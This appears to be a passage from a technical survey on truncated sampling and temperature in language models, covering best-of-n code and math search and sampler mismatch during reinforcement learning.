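A cutoff applies to one token at a time, so it doesn't track how unlikely the whole text is. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the model gives 20 tokens a probability of 0.05 each. Before any cutoff, every possible text has a probability of (1/20)^20, or about 10⁻²⁶. Top-p at 0.95 keeps 19 of the 20 tokens at every step, because 19 × 0.05 = 0.95. It still allows 19^20 of these very unlikely texts, or about 4 × 10²⁵.

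Suppose the model gives 19 tokens of a plain 20-token sentence a probability of 0.9 each, and gives the remaining token 0.01 at a step where another token has 0.96. The sentence's probability is 0.9^19 × 0.01, or about 0.00135, which makes it about 10²³ times as likely as any of the strange texts. A thousand draws with plain sampling would have about a 74 percent chance of including it. Top-p at 0.95 keeps only the 0.96 token at that step, so it can never produce the sentence.

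Top-p compares each token only with the alternatives at the same step. It can therefore produce a text made of mildly unlikely tokens, however improbable the whole text is, but not a text with even one unlikely token at a step where the model is confident.

Drawing more samples under the same cutoff explores the set of texts it allows more thoroughly but doesn't enlarge that set. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) describe truncated sampling as a walk down a pruned tree, where each surviving token is a branch and each finished text is a leaf. Their method writes one text greedily, then repeatedly returns to the most probable untried branch and continues greedily from there, so it never writes the same text twice. Given unlimited time, it would list every text that truncated sampling can produce and no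 others.

When allowed eight programs per problem, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters solved 53.1 percent of a set of programming problems this way, compared with 46.3 percent for eight ordinary min-p samples. Some of the random samples were repetitive, so there was room to improve without loosening the cutoff. Not every new branch is useful, though. The method abandons a branch once it matches an earlier text for ten tokens in a row, and more than 85 percent of the abandoned branches would have ended in the same final answer.

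A token-by-token cutoff can also prevent a text from ever ending. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) describes a network built so that the end-of-text token always ranks last. Plain sampling from this network finishes with probability 1, because the end token always has some chance of being picked. A cutoff that removes only the last-ranked token makes every text infinitely long. The paper offers modified versions of top-k and top-p that avoid the problem.

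Truncation also breaks the usual way of scoring a model against human text, which uses the same loss as training. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) points out that the score becomes infinite if the human text contains a single token that the cutoff excluded, even when truncation makes the generated text read better. *Sparse Text Generation* therefore proposed measures that stay finite when a token has zero probability.

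A sampler could instead favour texts that are probable as a whole. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tried this by applying temperature to the probabilities of whole sentences, and found that it performed poorly compared with token-by-token methods. A token-by-token cutoff's failure to track whole-text probability is therefore not obviously a defect, but it does mean that the cutoff doesn't reliably filter out strange texts.

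### Valid tokens ranked below invalid ones

A looser cutoff would do no harm if the tokens it let in were good. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether they are. It calls a token valid if at least one acceptable text continues from it. A distribution has order calibration if it never gives an invalid token a higher probability than a valid one. With order calibration, some cutoff at each step keeps all the valid tokens and no invalid ones.

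They found that real distributions are not like this. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had begun a short story with "In", and they forced it to continue with tokens from far down its ranking. After each forced token, the model finished the story greedily, and another language model scored the story out of 10, with 9 or more counting as valid.

| Rank of the forced token | How the story begins | Score |
|---|---|---|
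| 1 | In 2045 | 10 |
| 201 | In Obsidian City | 10 |
| 208 | Ineeded to write a story | 7 |
| 507 | Inebriated by the scent of rain | 10 |
| 10,002 | In Eco-Station 42 | 10 |
| 35,007 | In Darth Vader's castle | 10 |

No cutoff by rank can keep "Darth" and remove the fragment that produced "Ineeded". As the cutoff moved down the ranking, precision (the share of kept tokens that are valid) immediately fell sharply, while recall (the share of valid continuations that stay reachable) rose slowly and was still rising tens of thousands of ranks down.

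They then extended the test to three consecutive steps. At each step they took every tenth token among the top 1,000, which gave 100 candidates and a tree of a million branches. The model completed each branch greedily and the judge scored the results. A token counted as valid if any text that passed through it was valid. The researchers repeated this ten times, with random prompts for creative writing and similar open-ended tasks. For each point in the tree, they calculated the best trade-off between precision and recall that any cutoff could have achieved, even one that adjusted perfectly to the context. The best cutoffs still lost either precision or recall, and the trade-off got worse from the first step to the third.

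Two features of the test probably exaggerate the problem. The judge agreed with human labels only 81 percent of the time, and random labelling errors would make valid and invalid tokens look mixed even if the ranking were perfect. The labels also favour early steps. A token at the first step has 10,000 branches below it and counts as valid if any of them produces a good text, while a token at the third step has a single completion. That alone would cause some decline with depth. Still, the examples in the table show real mixing, and replacing greedy completions with ten sampled ones hardly changed the curves.

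Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied fourteen models. In a comparison of three families (Qwen-3, Llama-3 and Olmo-3) at nine sizes, larger models had a slightly better trade-off on average. But when they required a precision of 0.8, recall stayed low and did not improve steadily with size. Each figure averages only three positions and prompts, so small differences between models mean little.

To test whether losing these tokens affects the finished text, they built a filter that used the judge's labels to sample only valid tokens for the first two steps. They compared it with ordinary sampling rules, each at the best setting that kept at least 80 percent of texts valid. On a measure of how much texts differ in meaning, the filter scored 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for both top-p and plain sampling. Each score had a spread of more than 0.1, so the ranking is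 only suggestive. The filter isn't practical because it has to write and judge the continuations before it can choose a token.

### Probability piled on a few valid tokens

A model can rank tokens perfectly and still give some valid ones too little probability to be sampled in practice. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define shape calibration as giving each token a probability proportional to the number of valid texts that continue from it. Real models instead put most of the probability on a few valid tokens and spread the rest over a long tail. When asked for a random city in the world, GPT-5.5 answered "Valparaíso, Chile" the vast majority of the time.

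Some tasks, such as naming a random US state or writing random digits, have a complete list of valid answers, so the probabilities can be computed exactly. In these tasks, raising the temperature evened out the valid answers but moved probability into the invalid tail even faster. A mathematical model shows why. Suppose each token's probability is a fixed fraction q of the one ranked above it, and only the top two tokens are valid. The invalid tokens then have a total probability of q². Keeping that at 1 percent requires q = 0.1, so the first valid token gets 91 percent of the valid draws and the second gets 9 percent. That split has the same entropy as an even choice among 1.36 tokens instead of 2. After 20 such steps, the effective number of valid texts is about 0.04 percent of the actual number.

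Truncation can keep outputs both valid and varied if it cuts in the right place. One experiment used a rule that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, though not which ones they were, and kept that many from the top. On the US states task, this rule let Llama-3.1-8B name only real states and name them all equally often. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, so top-k, top-p and min-p fell short only because they cut in the wrong place. But the same rule also fell short when the task was to write random digits under a limit on their sum, which suggests that the ranking can be wrong too.

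### How small losses compound

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the losses from cutting off valid tokens multiply over a text. If a cutoff must either let in invalid tokens or exclude valid ones at many steps, then any cutoff that produces mostly valid texts must lose exponentially many of the valid texts it could have reached.

The proof rests on two products. The chance that a whole text is valid equals the product of the precision at each step, averaged over the prefixes that are still valid. The share of all valid texts that remain reachable equals the product of the recall at each step, averaged in a similar way. Taking negative logarithms turns both products into sums of losses, u_t for precision and v_t for recall:

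−log(share of output that is valid) = Σ u_t

−log(share of valid texts reachable) = Σ v_t

Call a step hard if keeping its precision loss at or below η always costs a recall loss of at least ρ. Suppose there are m hard steps and the sampler must produce valid texts with probability at least 1 − δ. The total precision loss can then be at most log(1/(1 − δ)), so fewer than log(1/(1 − δ))/η hard steps can exceed η. Every other hard step loses at least ρ in recall, which gives

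share of valid texts reachable ≤ exp(−ρ × (m − log(1/(1 − δ))/η))

whenever the number in brackets is positive. Suppose 90 percent of texts must be valid, and a text has 100 hard steps. At each of them, keeping the precision loss to 0.01 costs a tenth of the valid continuations, so ρ is about 0.105. The precision budget is also 0.105, which allows at most ten steps to exceed 0.01. The other 90 or so multiply together, and less than one valid text in 12,000 remains reachable.

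The theorem assumes that the sampler draws evenly from the tokens it keeps, whereas real samplers draw in proportion to probability. Suppose a cutoff keeps nine valid tokens and one invalid token that has 0.1 percent of the probability. Even draws would pick the invalid token 10 percent of the time, but a real sampler would pick it 0.1 percent of the time. A real sampler can therefore use a looser cutoff at the same level of validity, which keeps more valid texts reachable than the theorem suggests, though the sampler will seldom produce the rare ones.

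The proof also assumes that hard steps exist without showing how many a text has. The tree experiment tested three consecutive steps in open-ended writing, where many words fit. Calculations and programs have many steps with only one sensible next token, and those steps aren't necessarily hard. The theorem also counts every valid text equally, so a thousand trivial rewordings of one story count as much as a thousand different stories.

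For a search, the most important of the theorem's conditions is high validity. A chatbot that sends its first answer to a user needs nearly every sample to be good, but a program that can check its candidates may need only 1 in 100 to be valid. In the example above, accepting that lower rate raises the precision budget from 0.105 to 4.6, which allows 460 steps to exceed the limit. The text has only 100 hard steps, so the theorem no longer restricts how many valid texts stay reachable. The drawback of a looser cutoff is then that the program has to generate and check more bad samples.

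## How search that draws many samples sets temperature and cutoffs

A search that can discard its failures can run at a higher temperature than a chatbot, as developers of code-writing models noticed as early as 2021. How much higher depends largely on how many samples the search draws for each problem.

### Why the best temperature rises with the budget

Suppose a test has two questions. At a low temperature, a model solves the easy one 90 percent of the time and never solves the hard one. At a high temperature, it solves the easy one 50 percent of the time and the hard one 0.2 percent. The table gives the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, calculated with the pass@K formula.

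| Attempts | Easy, low T | Easy, high T | Hard, low T | Hard, high T | Average, low T | Average, high T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 45.0% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 0% | 2% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 18% | 50.0% | 59.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86% | 50.0% | 93.2% |

The high temperature first gives a better average than the low one at seven attempts. By then the model almost always solves the easy question at either temperature, so only the hard one can still change the average much.

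The best temperature for a whole test changes with the budget only because questions differ. For a single question, pass@K always rises with the chance that one attempt succeeds, so the temperature that is best for one attempt is also best for a thousand. In the example, the low temperature is best for the easy question at every budget, and the high one is best for the hard question. People often explain the pattern by saying that a larger budget rewards variety, an explanation that Jeong (2026) calls incomplete in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*

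Let p be a question's chance of success in one attempt, and p′ the rate at which p changes as the temperature rises. The average pass@K over all questions then changes at the rate

average of K × (1 − p)^(K−1) × p′

At K = 1, every question has a weight of 1. At K = 100, a question with p = 0.002 has a weight of 82, and one with p = 0.5 has a weight of about 10⁻²⁸, which is effectively zero.

Jeong proves that the best temperature never falls as the budget grows if two conditions hold. First, raising the temperature must increase success on low-success questions by a larger proportion than on high-success ones (or reduce it by a smaller proportion). Second, the average pass@K must have a single peak in temperature at every budget. The first condition matters because the rate above can be written as an average of the proportional change, p′/p, with weights p × (1 − p)^(K−1). Each extra attempt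 multiplies every weight by 1 − p, which shifts weight towards questions with low p. Under the first condition, p′/p is larger for those questions, so the average cannot fall as K grows, and extra attempts never favour a lower temperature.

When the first condition fails, the best temperature can fall as the number of attempts grows. In one of Jeong's examples, the setting t runs from 0 to 1, and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.7 − 0.6t on a fifth of the questions and p = 0.2 + 0.6t on the rest. The best t is 1 for a single attempt, 0.97 for two and 0.72 for three, and it approaches 0.42 as the budget grows. At t = 1, the first group has become the harder one, with p = 0.1 against 0.8 for the second. When the budget is large, a lower t works better because it raises success on the first group.

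The mathematics also indicates which questions benefit from heat. For an idealised temperature that acts on whole texts,

p′/p = (average score of all outputs − average score of correct outputs) / T²

where a text's score is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, up to a constant. Raising the temperature therefore helps when correct answers are less probable than the model's typical output, and hurts when they are already among its most probable texts. Jeong derives a similar formula for ordinary token-by-token temperature. He ran no models, so whether real questions meet his conditions has to come from experiments.

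### Settings for writing programs

The first clear evidence came from Codex, which Chen and colleagues tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with software tests. For a version with 679 million parameters, they found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, with top-p kept at 0.95 throughout.

The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with 100. A version trained further on correct, self-contained functions went from 37.7 to 77.5 percent. The higher figures assume that software tests are used to select a correct sample from the 100. When the sample with the highest average token log-probability was chosen instead, the second model solved only 44.5 percent. This method kept about a sixth of the gain from drawing 100 samples, so for many problems the sample the model rated most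 probable was wrong even though another was correct.

*Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) varied the prompt wording and the temperature for Codex on the same problems. The best temperatures were 0.0 and 0.2 for a single attempt, and 0.6 and 0.8 for ten or a hundred attempts. The configuration that worked best for one attempt trailed by 16.1 points at pass@10 and 42.7 points at pass@100. Users who want one program have mostly kept to low temperatures. *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (2024) describes a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.95 as common choices for generating code.

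Some searches use much higher temperatures. *DOCE* (2024) drew 50 candidate programs per problem from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, an open code model, with top-p at 0.95. The share of problems with at least one correct candidate peaked at temperatures between 1.6 and 1.8 on two sets of basic problems, and between 1.2 and 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The harder set did best at lower temperatures, whereas hard questions in the worked example favour higher ones, possibly because competition programs tend to be longer and so have more chances to become incoherent.

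*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system that drew up to millions of programs per problem but could submit only ten. It discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99 percent of the samples. It then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on extra inputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. On roughly a tenth of the problems, no sample passed the example tests.

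AlphaCode's developers used a sampling temperature of 0.25, which they call relatively high. During the final stage of training they had divided the logits by 0.2 before the softmax, so the model learned to fit the data at that setting. Dividing by 0.25 instead flattens the learned distribution as much as a temperature of 1.25 would flatten an ordinary model's. The developers found that the best temperature generally rose with the number of samples, but that solve rates changed little over a wide range of temperatures. They therefore used 0.25 in every experiment that combined the divided logits with GOLD, a training method that learns mainly from tokens to which the model already gives high probability. They used 0.12 with the divided logits alone and tuned the temperature separately in other experiments.

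The AlphaCode team also tried top-k and top-p sampling and searched exhaustively for good settings. Neither method gave a significant improvement, so AlphaCode sampled without a cutoff. Much of the variety in its samples came from the prompt. Half the samples were in Python and half in C++, and each prompt included random topic tags and a random difficulty rating between 800 and 3,500.

Drawing this many samples also gives a search more chances to find a wrong program that happens to pass the tests. To check for this, the developers took 50 problems that a smaller AlphaCode model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. On their original competition data, with about 12 tests per problem, 62 percent of these programs were wrong. Adding automatically generated tests, for a total of about 200 per problem, cut the figure to 4 percent. The same check on HumanEval, with about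 eight tests per problem, gave 30 percent. Pass@K figures measured with few tests therefore probably overstate how many problems a search has solved, especially at large sample budgets.

### How success varies with temperature, question by question

Averages over a whole test can't show whether the best temperature differs between questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured each question separately. They ran four open models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B) on LiveCodeBench, on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), and on Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what one character believes another believes. Depending on the model and test, they tried 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. They usually drew about 1,500 samples per question at each temperature, and about 10,000 for the harder programming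 questions. The sampling took about 14,000 GPU hours.

On nearly every question, the success rate either started at 1 and fell as temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and fell again. At T = 0 the model gives the same answer every time, so its success rate must be 0 or 1. At very high temperatures the text is close to random and success is near zero. For many easy questions the peak was just above T = 0, so a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong first choice.

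The evidence for a single peak is weaker than it looks from the smooth curves. Orly and colleagues estimated each curve by fitting a polynomial constrained to have only one peak, so every curve would have one regardless of the data. They report that only a negligible fraction of questions deviated from this pattern in the raw measurements, and that most of those deviations could have been noise.

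They define a question's hardness by the number of attempts it takes to reach a 63 percent chance of success:

H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

Here P is the chance that one attempt succeeds at the question's best temperature. The hard question in the earlier example, with P = 0.002, has a hardness of about 500. A question's efficient range is the set of temperatures at which the chance of success is at least half its peak. Harder questions had narrower efficient ranges. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the range narrowed by about 0.39 for each tenfold rise in hardness. For Mistral on the same problems, the trend was close to zero, at 0.05.

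The table gives the best single temperature for each budget.

| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
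| MATH-500 | Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hi-ToM | GPT-OSS 20B | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Hi-ToM | Mistral 7B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Hi-ToM | Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Hi-ToM | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The best temperature rises with the budget in most rows, as Du and colleagues also found, but on LiveCodeBench it doesn't change for GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-0.6B. Some of the differences between temperatures are small. With one attempt on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B solved 58.5 percent of the included questions at T = 0.1 and 57.3 percent at T = 1.

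The Hi-ToM temperatures are probably misleading. Each question has 15 options, and the analysis covers only questions that the models usually got wrong. Random guessing would find the right option within 16 tries about two thirds of the time, and almost always within 256. High temperatures may score well there because they bring the model closer to guessing.

On code and mathematics, the best temperature at the largest sampling budget lies between 0.7 and 1.3. At T = 1 with no cutoff, a sampler draws from the model's own distribution, so a large search does best when it samples from close to that distribution. Raising the temperature too far hurts results even with many attempts. With 512 attempts per question on LiveCodeBench, Mistral solved 89.1 percent of the included questions at T = 1, 65.9 percent at T = 1.5 and 4.4 percent at T = 2.

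### One tuned temperature against the best mix

If questions have different best temperatures, a program might do better by splitting its budget among several. Orly and colleagues worked out the best possible split. Suppose the program makes K_1 attempts at temperature T_1, K_2 at T_2 and so on, and P_q(T) is the chance that one attempt at question q succeeds at temperature T. The share of questions left unsolved is

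average over q of (1 − P_q(T_1))^K_1 × (1 − P_q(T_2))^K_2 × …

If the program could make fractional attempts, this would be a convex function of the K's, with no false minima, so a standard solver could find the best split. Rounding to whole attempts changes little. The split is fixed in advance for the whole test, so it does not depend on which question the program is facing.

For each fixed temperature, there was some budget at which the best mix of temperatures beat it by about 10 percent. Most of that advantage disappears if the single temperature can change with the budget. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench questions Mistral solved, excluding those it solved less than 0.1 percent of the time even at the best temperature for that question.

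| Attempts | T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | Best single T | Even spread over 16 temperatures | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 18.6% (T = 0.3) | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| 16 | 38.0% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 47.5% (T = 0.8) | 41.9% | 47.5% |
| 128 | 55.3% | 70.1% | 73.9% | 74.4% (T = 0.9) | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 66.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% | 89.1% (T = 1.0) | 83.3% | 89.1% |

In the complete LiveCodeBench results for all four models, at budgets up to 512, the best mix of temperatures never beat the best single temperature by more than about half a percentage point when both were tuned and scored on the same questions.

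Orly and colleagues explain this with two effects. One is that splitting the attempts between two temperatures halves the number that are useful for each question. Take two questions with different best temperatures, each solved 1 percent of the time at its own. If a program with 200 attempts gives 100 to each temperature, each question has a 63 percent chance of being solved, assuming the other temperature never solves it. If the program instead uses a compromise temperature for all 200, and each attempt there succeeds 0.6 percent of the time, the chance is 70 percent. At 0.4 percent, the chance is 55 percent and splitting is better. The compromise is therefore better unless it cuts each question's success rate to less than half its peak. In practice, each temperature also sometimes solves the other question, and if success rate plotted against temperature is bell-shaped, splitting is better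 once the peak rate is 1.65 times the rate at the compromise temperature.

The other effect is that only some of the questions depend on the temperature at any given budget. The benefit of an extra attempt on a question of hardness H, compared with a question whose hardness equals the budget K, is

(K / H) × exp(1 − K / H)

This reaches its maximum of 1 at H = K and falls on both sides. At K = 100, questions with a hardness between about 32 and 625 get at least 37 percent of the maximum. The model solves much easier questions at almost any sensible temperature and rarely solves much harder ones. Questions of similar hardness often have overlapping efficient ranges, so one temperature suits most of the questions for which the choice matters.

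An operator can therefore tune the temperature on questions that are easier or harder than those the program will face. Orly and colleagues tested this by giving the questions random weights, choosing the best temperature for the weighted set and scoring it on the original one. For Mistral on LiveCodeBench, about 90 percent of the choices lost less than a tenth of the score, even when the weighted set differed greatly from the original (a KL divergence above 3 nats). The choice was less reliable for small budgets. At K = 4 and the most extreme weights, only 70 percent of choices stayed within that margin.

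These results give little evidence about the deepest part of the tail, because the analysis excluded questions whose best success rate was below 0.1 percent, where the estimates were too noisy. The outcome of a million-sample search like AlphaCode's depends on questions with success rates roughly a thousand times lower than that limit, and their temperature curves could look quite different.

### Spreading samples evenly over temperatures

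Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, make a stronger case for mixing temperatures. They ran four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tests of mathematics, programming and social reasoning. For each question, they drew 1,024 samples at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 and one sample at T = 0, and counted the question as solved if any sample was correct. With the samples from all temperatures pooled, the models solved an average of 7.3 percentage points more questions than with only the 1,024 samples at T = 0.6, their default.

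The pooled run used about 12,300 samples per question, twelve times as many as the default run, so the 7.3 points reflect both mixing temperatures and drawing more samples. Wu and colleagues made one comparison with similar numbers of samples, using Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples at T = 0.7 solved no more problems, whereas pooling the temperatures gained 6.67 points, or two problems.

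The larger run at T = 0.7 produced some new correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers, which a model can guess correctly, so Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare the model's reasoning with human solutions on problems the model rarely solved. GPT-5 judged the new answers to be guesses. A check on the final answer alone, like AlphaCode's weak tests, counts more false successes as the number of samples grows.

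Wu and colleagues argue that some hard questions are solvable only at particular temperatures. Their main example asks how often a nested sine function crosses zero. At T = 0.7, 2 of 1,024 attempts found the right reduction, and at T = 0.9 none did. Chance could easily produce that difference, because even if the true rate at T = 0.9 were also 2 in 1,024, all 1,024 attempts would fail about 14 percent of the time. The evidence that mixing temperatures beats a single temperature for the same compute is also weak, since it rests on two extra problems out of 30, from one model.

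The larger samples of Orly and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the 7.3 points, which is that the default temperature of 0.6 was not tuned for 1,024 attempts. In their data, Qwen3-8B with 512 attempts on LiveCodeBench solved 93.0 percent of the included questions at T = 0.6 and 95.6 percent at its best temperature. Pooling attempts from many temperatures includes some from the good ones, so it partly corrects for a poor default.

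Orly and colleagues also found that an even spread did worse than a tuned single temperature on nearly every test, but seldom by much at large sample budgets. Their LiveCodeBench comparison is somewhat unfair to Wu and colleagues, because it spread samples over temperatures as high as 2.0 for Mistral and 4.2 for Qwen3-8B, and few attempts succeed at temperatures that high. An even spread that stops near 1.2 wastes fewer samples and remains a reasonable choice for an operator who has no questions with known answers to tune on.

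Wu and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation. They leave out temperatures 0.1 through 0.3, because higher temperatures could also produce what the model wrote at those settings. They also stop sampling a question early if at least 80 percent of the answers at each temperature agree and the agreed answer is the same at every temperature. This cut the computation by 27 to 46 percent, depending on the model, and lowered the average score by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

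### Who kept a cutoff

The table compares the published settings. A dash means that the description of the method covers temperature only.

| System or study | Temperature | Cutoff | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 2021 | 0.2 for one sample, 0.8 for 100 | top-p 0.95 | up to 100 |
| AlphaCode, 2022 | 0.25, equivalent to about 1.25 | none, after trying top-k and top-p | up to millions |
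| *DOCE*, 2024 | 1.6 for basic problems, 1.2 for competition problems | top-p 0.95 | 50 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 0 to 1.2, against a default of 0.6 | – | 1,024 per temperature |
| Polaris-4B-Preview, 2025 | 1.4 | – | 128 |
| Orly and colleagues, 2026 | 0.7 to 1.3 best for code and mathematics at 1,024 attempts | – | typically 1,500 per temperature |

Polaris-4B-Preview is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning, and its developers recommend T = 1.4. In Wu and colleagues' 128-sample test on the 30 AIME problems, with extended reasoning on, Polaris left three unsolved. The ordinary Qwen3-4B, pooled over temperatures from 0 to 1.4, also left three unsolved, though not the same three.

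Codex and *DOCE* both use a top-p of 0.95, but it excludes very different numbers of tokens. Temperature is usually applied before top-p, so raising it lets more tokens through the cutoff. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.96 and forty others 0.001 each. At T = 0.2, 0.8 or 1, top-p at 0.95 keeps only the leading token. At T = 1.2 it keeps 24 of the 41 tokens, and at T = 1.6 it keeps 36. If the software behind both papers followed the usual order, Codex's best setting for 100 samples excluded every alternative at a step like this, while the *DOCE* setting for basic problems allowed most of them.

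If top-p were applied before temperature instead, only the most likely token would survive at every temperature. Readers therefore can't tell much from "top-p 0.95" about which programs a search can find unless they also know the temperature and the order of the two steps.

AlphaCode's sweep is the most direct test in the table of whether a large search needs a cutoff. A cutoff did not help, but the developers don't report that it hurt. AlphaCode was already designed to discard 99 percent of its samples, so cleaner samples offered little advantage.

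## Truncation and temperature when models learn from their own samples

AlphaCode's search left the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses the samples to update it. The model writes several rollouts (attempts at a problem), and a checker scores them. An update then makes the tokens in the better rollouts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable, and the updated model writes the next batch. This is a search like best-of-n, except that its results affect later sampling.

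Training usually compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If the checker is a set of software tests, a rollout earns a reward r of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Its advantage is its reward minus the average of its group of G rollouts:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

If two of eight rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

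A cutoff on the rollouts limits what this search can find, because an excluded token never appears in a rollout and so never receives a reward directly. Its probability can still change, since the probabilities at each step must sum to one and every prediction uses the same network weights.

### Why importance weights can't recover an excluded token

One program usually generates the rollouts, and another, the learner, computes the updates. Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first program samples with top-p at 0.9. It keeps only A and B and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. If the learner applies no cutoff, it still gives C a probability of 0.1. This difference in which tokens are possible is called a support mismatch.

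Importance weighting is the standard correction for samples drawn from the wrong distribution. It weights each sample by π/μ, where π is the token's probability under the model and μ its probability under the sampler, so tokens that the sampler draws too often count for less.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability, π | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sampler with top-p 0.9, μ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
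| Importance weight | 0.90 | 0.90 | undefined |
| Sampler with T = 2 and no cutoff, μ | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Importance weight | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Suppose only C leads to a right answer. The model's true average reward is 0.1, but the estimate from top-p rollouts is zero however many are drawn, because no weight can correct for a token that never appears. The weights on A and B are equal, so they only shrink every update by a tenth. With T = 2 the correction works, because the sampler draws C almost twice as often as the model would and each draw gets a weight of about a half, which brings the average to 0.1.

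### How the mismatch moves the model

When a rollout contains token a with advantage A, a simple update with step size η changes the logit of each token v at that position by

η × A × (1 if v is a, otherwise 0, minus π(v))

If every rollout had the same advantage c, the average change would be η × c × (μ − π). Without a cutoff, μ equals π, so the average change is zero. With top-p in the example, the average changes for A, B and C are +0.067ηc, +0.033ηc and −0.1ηc. A positive c therefore moves the model towards the truncated distribution, while a negative c moves it away and makes C more probable even though C is never sampled.

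Advantages within a group sum to zero, but their average over tokens can still be negative, because updates usually count every token equally and wrong answers tend to be longer. If a correct answer of 200 tokens has an advantage of 0.5 and a wrong one of 800 tokens has −0.5, the average over tokens is −0.3. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that the sampler determines whether a negative average raises or lowers the model's entropy. When the sampler uses top-k, top-p, min-p or a temperature below 1 and the learner doesn't apply the same setting, a negative average raises entropy and a positive one lowers it. Temperatures above 1 without a cutoff reverse both effects.

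They tested this by training a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, sampling its answers with top-k 20 and then top-p 0.95. When answers that ran past the length limit counted as failures, the average advantage was negative. Entropy rose from 0.3 nats to more than 0.5 by step 17, and accuracy fell from 45.8 percent to 28.1 percent at step 25 and zero at step 50. When the learner applied the same cutoff as the sampler, accuracy reached 69.2 percent after 100 steps.

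Wang and colleagues found that importance weights removed only 2 percent of the entropy difference between runs that counted over-length answers as failures and runs that left them out of the update. This is close to what the theory predicts when the cutoff keeps 99 percent of the probability. Adjusting the advantages to average zero over tokens only postponed the explosion by 17 or 18 steps, because failed answers also include positions where the model is less confident and the cutoff removes more probability. The size of the effect varies between models. OLMo-3-7B's entropy drifted in the same direction, but only about an eighth as far.

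### Replaying the cutoff or removing it

Developers can remove the mismatch by applying the sampler's cutoff to the learner too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes a technique for this, Keep Sampling Mask. The sampler saves a mask, a record of which tokens survived the cutoff at each step, and the learner sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero before it computes the update. In the example, the learner then also gives A and B probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. DeepSeek says truncation keeps samples good but, without the mask, breaks the assumptions of importance sampling and destabilises training. It also reports that top-p with the saved mask preserves "language consistency", which presumably means that answers don't drift from one language to another.

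The alternative is to sample without a cutoff. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stale but Stable*, where a 30-billion-parameter model trained on rollouts from slightly outdated copies of itself. They call it the simpler option and note that Microsoft AI instead replays the mask for the reasoning model described in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

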